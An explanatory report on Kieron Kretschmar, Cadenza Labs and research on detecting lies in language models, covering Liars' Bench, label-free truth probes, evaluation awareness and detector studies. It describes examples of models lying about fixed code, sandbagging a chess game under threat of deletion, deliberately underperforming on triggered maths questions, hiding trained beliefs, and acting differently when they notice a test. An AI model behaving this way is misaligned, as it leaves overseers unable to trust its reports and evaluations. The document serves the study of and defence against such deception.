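# Kieron Kretschmar and Cadenza Labs: research on honesty in language models

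## Kretschmar's public record: education, posts and co-authors

Kieron Kretschmar is an AI safety researcher who studies how to tell when a language model is lying. They work at Cadenza Labs, a small AI safety group, and are a doctoral researcher at the University of Stuttgart in Germany. Kretschmar is the first author of *Liars' Bench* (November 2025), a collection of lies and honest statements by language models for testing lie detectors. In summer 2026, Kretschmar and a colleague, Walter Laurito, were the scientific leads of Aletheia's Quest, a public competition to build better lie detectors.

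Lie detection matters for AI oversight because much of that oversight consists of asking models questions. Developers and government institutes ask a model whether it finished a task, why it took some action or whether it can do something dangerous, and a false answer can defeat the check. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that misalignment, a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, is hardest to correct when the model conceals it. They add that a lie detector would not make the model behave better but would make hiding harder. *Lie and deception detectors*, an entry in Shallow Review's online survey of AI safety research, lists uses that include auditing a model before release, monitoring it once it is in wide use, and catching "sandbagging", where a model underperforms on purpose so that a test understates its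 abilities.

Even a very good detector scores only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. Operators also need a way to act on what the detector finds. How good the detector has to be depends on its use. In *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish a "weak hope" from a "strong hope". Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many, and a moderate signal is enough, even if the detector is really picking up general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, it supports confident claims about what a model believes, such as an at least 95% chance that the model does not believe it has some particular goal. They consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods and the weak one still plausible.

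### Lies, detectors and scores

Kretschmar and their co-authors count a model's statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. The definition comes from the philosopher Don Fallis. The call for datasets that preceded the competition, Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026), includes an example in which a model runs tests on a piece of code, the tests fail, and the model then tells the user that it has fixed the code and that the code now runs. The model has the test results, so it apparently believes its statement is false.

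This definition of lying doesn't require an intent to mislead, so it is broader than everyday usage, which usually does. Researchers in the field differ on whether to require intent. Leaving it out simplifies labelling, since one needs to establish only what the model believes and not what it was trying to achieve, but belief is still hard to establish. An honest mistake is not a lie, and Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise.

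Researchers also use a working definition of "belief". They ask the model a question in a setting where nothing pushes it to lie, and if it answers consistently, they treat the answer as its belief. A contrary statement elsewhere then counts as a lie. The weak point is the assumption that the belief stays the same across settings. A model playing a company's press officer may be lying about a product recall, or it may, as Hopkins and colleagues suggest, hold different beliefs while it holds the persona. In the second case the label "lie" is wrong, and a detector trained on such labels learns to detect a change of setting.

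A lie detector is any method that scores how likely a model's statement is to be a lie. Black-box methods use only the model's text and its answers to further questions. The simplest is to ask the model "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues tried this on several open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and got better results when they asked in the third person whether the AI in the transcript had lied. They suggest this may be because a model in the middle of a role-play avoids breaking character. Another black-box method is to have a second model read the conversation and judge whether the first model lied.

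White-box methods may do all of this and may also read the model's internals, such as its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The usual white-box tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. EleutherAI (2026), a research group that entered the competition, built a simple one. The team took cases in which a model had instructions to lie and separated those where it lied from those where it stayed honest. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the honest average from the lying one, which gave a direction, *w*, that points from honesty towards lying. The probe scores a new statement with activations *h* by computing *w · h*, which is larger the further *h* extends in that direction. Using the same instruction in both groups is a sensible precaution, because the probe might have learned to recognise the instruction if only the lying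 group had received it.

To compare detectors, researchers need a common measure, and the usual one is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest statement: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose that a detector gives four statements these scores:

| Statement | What it is | Score |
|---|---|---|
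| A | lie | 0.9 |
| B | lie | 0.4 |
| C | honest | 0.6 |
| D | honest | 0.2 |

Two lies and two honest statements make four pairs. Lie A scores above both C and D. Lie B scores above D but below C. The detector therefore orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. With *m* lies and *n* honest statements, AUROC is the share of the *m × n* pairs in which the lie scores higher, with each tie counted as half a pair.

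Unlike AUROC, accuracy, the share of statements that the detector classifies correctly, depends on the chosen threshold. If everything above 0.5 counts as a lie, the detector in the example catches A, misses B and wrongly flags C, for an accuracy of 50%. With the threshold at 0.3, it catches both lies and wrongly flags only C, so accuracy rises to 75% even though the scores and the AUROC are unchanged. Hopkins and colleagues report AUROC because a detector can rank statements well and still have a badly placed threshold, though using a detector in practice still requires choosing one. Before any special training, the AUROC of one model they tested, Gemma-3-27B, ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the type of lie and the form of the question, or from slightly worse than guessing to ranking four pairs in five correctly.

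### Career and collaborators

The fullest biography of Kretschmar is two sentences on the competition's website, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). It describes Kretschmar as co-scientific lead, a researcher at Cadenza Labs and a doctoral researcher at Stuttgart "studying evaluation awareness", with a master's degree (M.Sc.) cum laude from the University of Amsterdam. The University of Stuttgart's staff entry, *Kieron Kretschmar*, confirms the M.Sc. and the doctoral post but adds little beyond a project title and an office.

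These two sources establish what Kretschmar does but give few dates. Neither gives the subject or year of the Amsterdam degree, the date Kretschmar joined Cadenza Labs or the start of the doctorate. The only firm dates are November 2025 for *Liars' Bench* and summer 2026 for the competition. Searches under Kretschmar's name turn up no thesis, blog post, second paper or recorded talk, and no first-person account of how they came to work on lie detection. Without start dates, it is unclear whether the doctoral topic grew out of *Liars' Bench* or preceded it.

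*Liars' Bench* is the one research paper that bears Kretschmar's name. It contains 72,863 labelled examples from four open-weight models. Its authors, in order, are Kretschmar, Laurito, Sharan Maiya and Samuel Marks. By convention, the first author of a machine learning paper is usually the person who did the most work, but the order doesn't show who had which idea or ran which experiment. The competition biography says only that Kretschmar "co-authored" the paper.

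Three of the four authors work at Cadenza Labs. In a funding application written after a grant ran out in September 2023, the group described itself as four alumni of SERI-MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety research. Laurito leads the group's research and does some of it himself. He is a PhD student at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and the FZI, a research centre in the same city. He earlier contributed to inspect_ai, the UK AI Security Institute's software library for evaluating models. He shared the scientific lead of the competition with Kretschmar.

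Maiya works on lie detection at Cadenza Labs. Maiya is also a PhD student at the University of Cambridge's Language Technology Lab, on leave in 2026 to study model identity and character as a student researcher at Google DeepMind. A fourth Cadenza researcher, Jord Nguyen, helped organise the competition but is not an author of *Liars' Bench*. Nguyen previously held research fellowships at Pivotal Research and Apart Research.

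Marks is the co-author from outside the group and the link to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Shallow Review includes Marks and Maiya in its short list of names in the field. It also credits Marks as a co-author of a second paper on the subject, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, with Rowan Wang and Fabien Roger of Anthropic. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic treats lie detection and honesty training as closely related aims. If developers can train a more honest version of a model, they can ask that version to identify the original's lies. This might help them audit the original before release or, more speculatively, set rewards while it is still in training. A good detector might also help train an honest model, if it is robust enough to keep working when used in training. Kretschmar's paper therefore has a co-author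 with a close interest in the use of such detectors at a company that builds the models, though this does not show how the four divided the work.

### The doctoral project at Stuttgart

Kretschmar's doctoral project, "Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models", is part of Thilo Hagendorff's AI safety group at the University of Stuttgart. The group, which the university also calls IRIS3D, studies the behaviour of language models empirically, partly with ideas from cognitive science. According to its web page, *AI Safety*, Hagendorff holds a grant with the same title as Kretschmar's project from Schmidt Sciences, a US philanthropic organisation. He holds another from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose title matches the project of a second doctoral student, Lucas Florin. Each grant probably pays for one doctoral post, but the university does not say so. It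 announced both grants on 2 February 2026, but that date does not show when Kretschmar joined the group. Schmidt Sciences also supports Aletheia's Quest, so it funds both strands of Kretschmar's work. Neither the university nor Cadenza Labs says the two awards are connected.

In research on people, the Hawthorne effect is a change in participants' behaviour caused by knowing that they are being observed. The name comes from the Hawthorne Works, a factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers' output in the 1920s and 1930s. The term's usefulness is disputed even in research on people. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, which *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites, has a subtitle that calls for new concepts to study the effects of taking part in research. Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem applied the term to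 AI before the Stuttgart group did, in *The Hawthorne effect in reasoning models* (2025), which *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites.

A language model shows such an effect when it recognises that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness, and then behaves differently. The University of Stuttgart explains the concern in its notice of the grants, *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026). If models adapt strategically when they recognise a test, benchmark results and any oversight based on them become unreliable. The problem also affects lie detection, because researchers mostly study lies in staged scenarios, and a model that recognises the staging may not lie as it would in ordinary use. Cooney and colleagues list evaluation awareness among the obstacles to confident claims about what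 a model believes.

Hagendorff (2026) used evaluation awareness as one of three example projects in *Exploring AI Safety Research*, a set of slides from May. That month, Amelie Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff released the group's main result on the subject, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. Kretschmar is not an author. Florin's University of Stuttgart staff entry, *Lucas Florin*, lists the paper under those three names, as a spotlight paper accepted for 2026 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

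Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff tested eight open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each. The first measured how harmful the answers were, on a scale from 0 to 4. In the second, models chose between aligned and misaligned options in situations where misbehaviour would be useful to them. The other two covered moral dilemmas and political opinions. The study concerned cases where a model expresses awareness of being tested, for example by writing in its chain of thought that the question looks like a test.

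The team compared answers to the same prompt with and without a remark about testing in the chain of thought, in three ways. First, they ran each model ten times per prompt and sorted the runs by whether the remark appeared spontaneously. This can show only a correlation, since whatever prompted the remark may also have changed the answer. Second, they inserted a remark into chains of thought that lacked one, either at the start or about a third of the way through, and let the model continue from there. As a control, they inserted self-reflective sentences unrelated to testing. Third, they cut chains of thought off just before the first remark and had the model retry from that point until it finished without one.

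The measure of change was Cohen's ω, which compares two distributions of answers. If a share *q* of the answers falls into some category without the remark and a share *p* with it, one computes (*p* − *q*)²/*q* for each category, adds up the results and takes the square root. A move from an even split to 55/45 gives ω = 0.1. By Cohen's own convention 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 a medium one and 0.5 a large one. Pooled over the eight models, the results were:

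| Comparison | Size of the shift |
|---|---|
| Remark inserted a third of the way in | ω of 0.06 or less on all four benchmarks |
| Natural remark removed | ω of 0.12 or less |
| Remark inserted at the start, political benchmark | ω = 0.27; 11.3 percentage points towards noncommittal answers |
| Remark occurring of its own accord | ω of 0.31 or less; at most 3.7 percentage points, mainly on safety |

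Results on the benchmark of aligned and misaligned choices did not change in any condition or for any model. Knecht and her co-authors conclude that noticing a test is different from exploiting it, and that the models seem to settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

The results support a limited effect, with some qualifications. If models do settle early, a remark inserted a third of the way through comes too late to change much, so the near-zero figure there is weaker evidence than it looks. Inserting the remark at the start is the more demanding test, and it produced a clear shift on political questions. Pooling the results also hides differences between models. On the political benchmark, GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 percentage points towards left-leaning answers (ω = 0.41), while other models moved towards noncommittal ones. Qwen3-32b alone accounted for most of the change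 on safety. The models rarely behaved unsafely to begin with, so awareness of a test could not make them look much safer.

Joseph Bloom reached a different conclusion in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, which the AI research company Goodfire also published in May 2026. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff object that parallel work that disagrees with theirs draws its causal results from one model on one benchmark. Their study is broader, but it covers only awareness that a model expresses. When the team removed remarks expressing this awareness, the models often wrote new ones, and many attempts reached the limit of 20 tries. This could mean that the models were still aware even when they didn't say so.

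If a model knows it is being evaluated but never says so, that awareness would have to show up in its activations, if anywhere, and probes are one way to look for it. Kretschmar has tested lie detectors, so this kind of work would be familiar to them. They have not yet published a paper on evaluation awareness, and there is no public information on whether their doctorate will take this direction.

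## Cadenza Labs' early experiments on probes for truth

Cadenza Labs worked on probes for about two years before it published anything on testing lie detectors. Its early aim was to learn what a model believes by reading the model's activations instead of its text. With a reliable probe, one could check whether a model that presents a statement as true also represents it as true internally. Kretschmar is not named in the group's late-2023 funding application or listed as an author on its early papers, so this section describes the group's work rather than Kretschmar's.

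### Founding and agenda

The group began as NotodAI Research, a team in the winter 2022 cohort of SERI-MATS. Kaarel Hänni, the team's theorist, described each member's role in a post on the forum LessWrong. Walter Laurito and Kay Kozaronek ran experiments, and Georgios Kaklamanos coordinated the team and helped explain its work. These four are presumably the "four SERI-MATS alumni" in the group's funding application on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that supports work on AI risk, had paid for the group's work from April to September 2023. In the application, the group asked for enough money to pay four people for three months or, preferably, five people for six months, with an office and computing power.

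Cadenza Labs worked mostly on finding concepts such as truth in a model's activations without using labels. Its research agenda also included understanding the natural units in which a neural network computes and, more generally, how language models think.

Hänni's post explains how such a search might work. Training a probe normally requires labelled examples, and for some concepts nobody has the labels. Researchers can instead write down relations that the concept must satisfy and look for something in the activations that satisfies them. For truth, one such relation is that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Hänni proposed adding rules of inference and the laws of probability. He also suggested looking for planning in a game-playing system, where the value of a position should equal the value of the best available move. The team had not yet run any of these new experiments.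 Hänni noted that some contrived feature might satisfy the relations just as well as the intended one, but he hoped that searching only among features the model had learned would rule most of these out.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

The group built on Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a way to train a truth probe without labels, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. For a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?", researchers write two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No", run both through the model and record the activations. One of the statements is true, but the method does not use information about which one.

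The two statements also differ in their last word. A probe could be perfectly consistent by giving every "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and every "No" statement a probability of 0, regardless of which statements are true. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the activations by subtracting the average activation for all "Yes" statements from that of each "Yes" statement, and doing the same for the "No" statements.

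The probe then takes a weighted sum of the normalised activations and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Let *p*⁺ be the probability it gives to the "Yes" statement and *p*⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" statement. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For example:

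| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The trained probe's score for a question is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. The first row gives 0.85, which would normally mean "yes". This reading is uncertain because the last two rows give opposite answers with the same loss, so training can just as well produce a probe whose high scores mean "false". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test data and reported the more accurate one. They also described how statements joined by "and" could, in principle, identify the correct reading without labels.

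With that allowance, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, over ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In a test more relevant to lying, the team put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This didn't affect most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations apparently still held the right answer when the model gave a wrong one, though this evidence comes from a single model that is now very old.

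### The elk library

The group worked with EleutherAI to rebuild the CCS code as an open-source library called elk, short for "eliciting latent knowledge". It could use several graphics processors at once and load models from Hugging Face, the main public repository of models.

Much of the group's work on elk was meant to make CCS more consistent. EleutherAI noted that its accuracy could vary a great deal between runs, datasets and models. The group tried layer ensembling, which combines probes from several of the model's layers. It also tried training a separate probe for each prompt template, the fixed wording into which a question is inserted, and combining those. The group found that CCS lost accuracy when they normalised the activations of all templates together. The difference in activations between "Yes" and "No" statements varies by template, so subtracting a common average removes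 only part of this difference. The application gives no figures for any of this.

The group added Platt scaling to resolve the unknown sign. This standard method fits a curve to a probe's scores so that they match known answers. If the probe's sign is wrong, the fitted slope is negative and reverses it. This works, but it needs some labelled examples, so the complete procedure is no longer free of labels. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, includes CCS as one of its methods and still uses labels to set the sign of the CCS score.

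In spring 2023, EleutherAI and outside collaborators began a more ambitious attempt to improve CCS. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". Laurito was a co-author, and this is probably the joint paper that the group's application mentions. The method, VINC-S, added a requirement that paraphrases of a statement receive similar scores, and it could also use labels. The researchers tested it on models trained to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained the probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes could find the right answers to hard questions with Bob. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a probe that used only the difference between the average activations of true and false statements.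 The term that rewarded opposite scores for a statement and its negation, which is the central idea of CCS, made results worse.

EleutherAI's library then moved towards probes trained with labels. Cadenza Labs made its own copy in September 2023 to keep developing label-free methods, which it thought had more potential for supervising models on questions that people cannot answer. The developers submitted the software to a journal as *elk* in December 2023, and it appeared in October 2025 under a new name, *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025).

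### What does the probe measure?

In its application, the group said it had been investigating since April 2023 whether "we're measuring what we think that we're measuring", which it called a "foundational" question. High accuracy does not answer this question, because a probe that correctly sorts film reviews into positive and negative may be detecting the model's belief about each review or only something that correlates with the right answer. The group decided to make CCS more robust first. This was a reasonable first step, though a robust probe can still consistently measure the wrong thing.

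In December 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google published strong evidence that this happens, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They first proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter "q", a probe can output (1, 0) for the pair if the question has the property and (0, 1) if it doesn't. The loss is zero in both cases. The proof doesn't show that training would find such probes, so the team also ran experiments.

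Farquhar and colleagues took prompts about film reviews and added the word "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. CCS probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, which showed that contrived features like Hänni's were easy to produce. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that CCS finds whatever is most prominent in the activations. They expected later methods to have a similar problem, because a model that can simulate other people's beliefs will contain many features that look like beliefs.

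### Cluster-Norm

In July 2024, Cadenza responded with *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024), which proposed a different way to normalise the activations. Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund supported Laurito and Hänni during part of the work.

They begin with why prominent features win. Let *A* be a probe's reading of the "Yes" statement and *B* its reading of the "No" statement, before conversion to probabilities. The variance of the difference between them is

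Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The first two terms are large when the readings are strong, and the last term increases the total when the readings have opposite signs. CCS roughly rewards this confidence and consistency, so it tends to pick the direction in which the pairs differ most, whatever that direction represents.

It is still odd that "Banana" should matter, since the word appears in both halves of a pair and ought to cancel out. Laurito and colleagues argue that models also represent combinations of features, so the difference between the "positive" and "negative" statements is itself slightly different when "Banana" follows. Suppose that along some direction this difference is 3 on average for "Banana" prompts and 1 for "Shed" prompts, and that the sentiment of the review adds or subtracts 0.5. Ordinary normalisation subtracts the overall average, 2. Cluster-Norm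 subtracts the average of each group:

| Prompt | Difference | Minus overall average | Minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, positive review | 3.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Banana, negative review | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shed, positive review | 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Shed, negative review | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

In the third column the sign gives the random word, and in the fourth it gives the sentiment.

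In practice, the method infers the groups from the model's activations. It averages the activations of the two statements in each pair and runs a standard clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, on the averages. Averaging is meant to cancel any differences between the two statements, including which one is true, so that the clusters reflect only distracting features. The method then normalises each cluster separately and trains CCS or another label-free probe as usual.

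The team's main tests used Mistral-7B, a model about a tenth the size of Chinchilla. They trained 50 probes in each setting and applied the clustering only during training. The test data received ordinary normalisation, because a useful probe should also work on data that does not fit the clusters it learned from. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Test | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | Probe trained with labels |
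|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| True and false claims, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| The same claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The first result is the clearest. A simpler label-free method, which takes the direction of greatest variance, improved even more, from 0.51 to 0.81. Gains were similar on most of five other models. The result with Alice is harder to interpret. The simpler method barely improved there (0.68 to 0.69), and on one small model, Phi-2, Cluster-Norm did worse than ordinary normalisation. Laurito and colleagues credit the improvement in CCS to the removal of Alice's opinion, but this explanation is incomplete, because they also report that only a few of the original Mistral probes had followed her opinion and most had failed in some other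 way.

They could not reproduce another of the Google team's experiments at all. In it, Alice never states an opinion about the text in question, but earlier examples show her giving wrong answers whenever the text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla had learned to predict her wrong answers. None did on Mistral-7B, with or without Cluster-Norm. Laurito and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the smaller model does not represent her bias as prominently. Mistral's own accuracy on questions about companies did fall, from 0.96 to 0.39. Most probes remained highly accurate, so the activations still contained the right answer when the model gave a wrong one, as with UnifiedQA.

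The last two rows of the table show a limitation that the paper acknowledges. The "Professor Smith" prompt asks the model to answer carefully, as an expert would, and raised the accuracy of CCS by about ten points regardless of normalisation. This framing should matter little if the probe detects what the model itself knows. Cluster-Norm removes distractions but does not separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. This is a serious gap for lie detection, as in the earlier example of the model playing a press officer.

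The method also assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the truth. According to the paper, this seems to hold in practice but may need more study. The assumption could fail because both halves of a pair contain the same film review, so their average might well reflect how positive the review is. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, every pair in a cluster would have the same correct answer, and normalising the cluster would remove the signal the probe is supposed to find.

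### From building probes to testing detectors

Others have since fixed some of the technical faults of CCS. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) reformulated it as a problem with an exact solution. Their version performs about as well and no longer depends on the random starting point. Label-free training has also gone well beyond probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet that was trained without human labels and was comparable to one trained with them. Reliability remains a problem, however. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested existing and new methods under three realistic difficulties, and none consistently did well on all three.

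Cadenza Labs changed direction sometime between July 2024 and November 2025. Its early Manifund profile described it as an organisation "focusing on Conceptual Interpretability". Cluster-Norm, from July 2024, belongs to that programme, but *Liars' Bench*, from November 2025, does not. The journal article on the library came out just before *Liars' Bench*, but it describes software from 2023 and is little evidence of what the group was doing by then. The people changed too. Hänni, the research lead in 2023, listed only Caltech as his affiliation on the Cluster-Norm paper, and Laurito is the only one of the original four who is an author of *Liars' Bench*.

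## Liars' Bench: the joint paper and later tests of its claims

Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks collected lies and honest statements from four models for *Liars' Bench*. Cooney and colleagues list the models as Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B.

The 72,863 examples form seven datasets, which Cadenza Labs classifies by what the lie is about and why the model lies. The lie may be about the world, as in trivia, or about the model itself, including its abilities and past actions. A lie is "encouraged" if something in the conversation prompts it, such as an instruction, a role or a goal, and "inherent" if it comes from training, as when a developer has taught a model to behave differently after a trigger phrase.

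*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) and Cooney and colleagues describe these settings:

| Setting | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Answers wrongly on instruction about a statement it otherwise gets right |
| Harm pressure, choice | Chooses a different answer from its usual one when the user's purpose seems harmful |
| Harm pressure, knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer when the user states a harmful purpose |
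| Convincing game | Claims the opposite of its established description of itself |
| Soft trigger | Does badly on a set of yes-or-no questions, because of its training, when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase |
| Gender secret | Treats the user as having a fixed gender, because of its training, but denies knowing it |

The variety of settings makes it harder for a detector to succeed by accident. A detector that has learned to recognise an instruction to lie may do well on the first setting, but the last setting contains no such instruction. A model's claim not to know the user's gender also reads the same whether it is true or false.

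To label responses, the researchers treat a model's consistent answers to repeated, neutral questions as its belief, EleutherAI explains. If a model answers a computer security question correctly every time under neutral questioning, but wrongly when the user mentions breaking into someone's account, the wrong answer counts as a lie. A model that doesn't know the answer tends to answer inconsistently, so the procedure helps separate lies from ignorance. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) says earlier benchmarks often confused the two.

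Evidence of what a model believes can also come from the conversation itself. In Cadenza Labs' example of a model that claims its code runs, the transcript includes the failed tests, so nobody needs to question the model separately. This makes the lie easy to label, but any detector that can read the test results can also catch it easily.

### Do detectors work on new types of lie?

According to Hopkins and colleagues, the main finding of *Liars' Bench* is that detectors fail to generalise across types of lie. Cooney and colleagues add that two established kinds of detector performed close to chance in many settings: probes on activations, and classifiers that use a model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions. *Beyond Liars' Bench* reports that detectors fail particularly often when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie.

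Hopkins and colleagues tested one possible explanation, which is that many detectors learn from lies someone else wrote for the model, and these may differ from the lies a model produces itself. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples of on-policy behaviour, meaning behaviour the models produced themselves, from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, the prompt tells a chess-playing model that its developers will delete it if its rating rises too high. The model then picks a weak move and insists that it is the best one.

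They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie, using half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. On types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On types left out of training, it levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and training on more types of lie together did not help.

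This result agrees with *Liars' Bench*. It also makes it less convincing that the problem comes from training on other people's lies, since training on a model's own lies did not solve it. That explanation could still hold for probes, because the team fine-tuned models to answer a question and did not train any probes on activations.

Detectors mostly transferred between settings that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models denying that they could draw pictures with text characters also worked on the chess setting, where models likewise pretend to be less able than they are. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

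Some detectors may work across types of lie. In the same study, the much larger Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 without fine-tuning, though this may partly reflect how obvious the lies were. In the debate scenarios, for instance, the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) told the model to lie. Still, a large model that reads the transcript may not need earlier examples of a type of lie to detect it.

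The labels are another weak point. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review them with access to the correct answers, and about 25% changed. In one setting, models learned from examples that a star marks the correct answer, then chose a wrong starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. The team labelled these explanations as lies, but concedes that the model may have no access to the reason for its choice. If so, the model is inventing an explanation rather than hiding the real one, and a detector has no hidden belief to find.

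Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a parallel study at Anthropic, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, with Marks as senior author. They used Claude models in five settings, some of which overlap with those of *Liars' Bench*, and also tried to make the models more honest. Training on honest answers to prompts that encourage deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%.

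Detection improved less. Asking a model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best method, which used an honesty-trained model as the classifier, reached 0.88. Probes did poorly in early tests, so the team dropped them. But a detector built for a single setting, harm pressure, caught every lie there. It used one feature in Claude Haiku 3.5's activations that corresponded to the correct multiple-choice answer. This fits *Liars' Bench*, where the difficulty is finding one detector for many kinds of lie. A later paper, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), argues for targeted detectors and thanks Kretschmar and Laurito for sharing their datasets.

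### Do models trained to lie know the truth?

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on two kinds of lie. For the first, they prompted 31 open-weight models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, to answer trivia questions either honestly or falsely. Half of the prompts for lying also told the model to defend its lie if challenged. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The test set had about 5,000 samples.

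For the second, they built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models. One type believes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. All of them mention the hidden behaviour in their chain of thought and deny it in their answer.

The team compared four detectors:

- A chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer but not the system prompt, and rates how likely a lie is.
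- The Apollo probe, based on earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, learns from the model's activations on true and false facts under honest or deceptive instructions. It averages its score over the whole reply.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, a new method, asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 fixed yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".

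All four detectors did better on prompted lies with more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's performance and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities did much worse on lies instilled by training. Balanced accuracy in the table averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed as honest, so 0.5 is chance.

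| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted | Balanced accuracy: trained | AUROC: prompted | AUROC: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This comparison favours the judge because the team selected training examples whose chain of thought showed the hidden belief.

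Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it still tends to score lies above honest statements, although its yes-or-no classifications are barely better than chance. Cooney and colleagues had set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests, which did not suit the new setting. An apparent error in the threshold code had also affected the original Apollo work, which reported catching 96% of lies in a role-play dataset while wrongly flagging 1% of honest replies. Correcting the error reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

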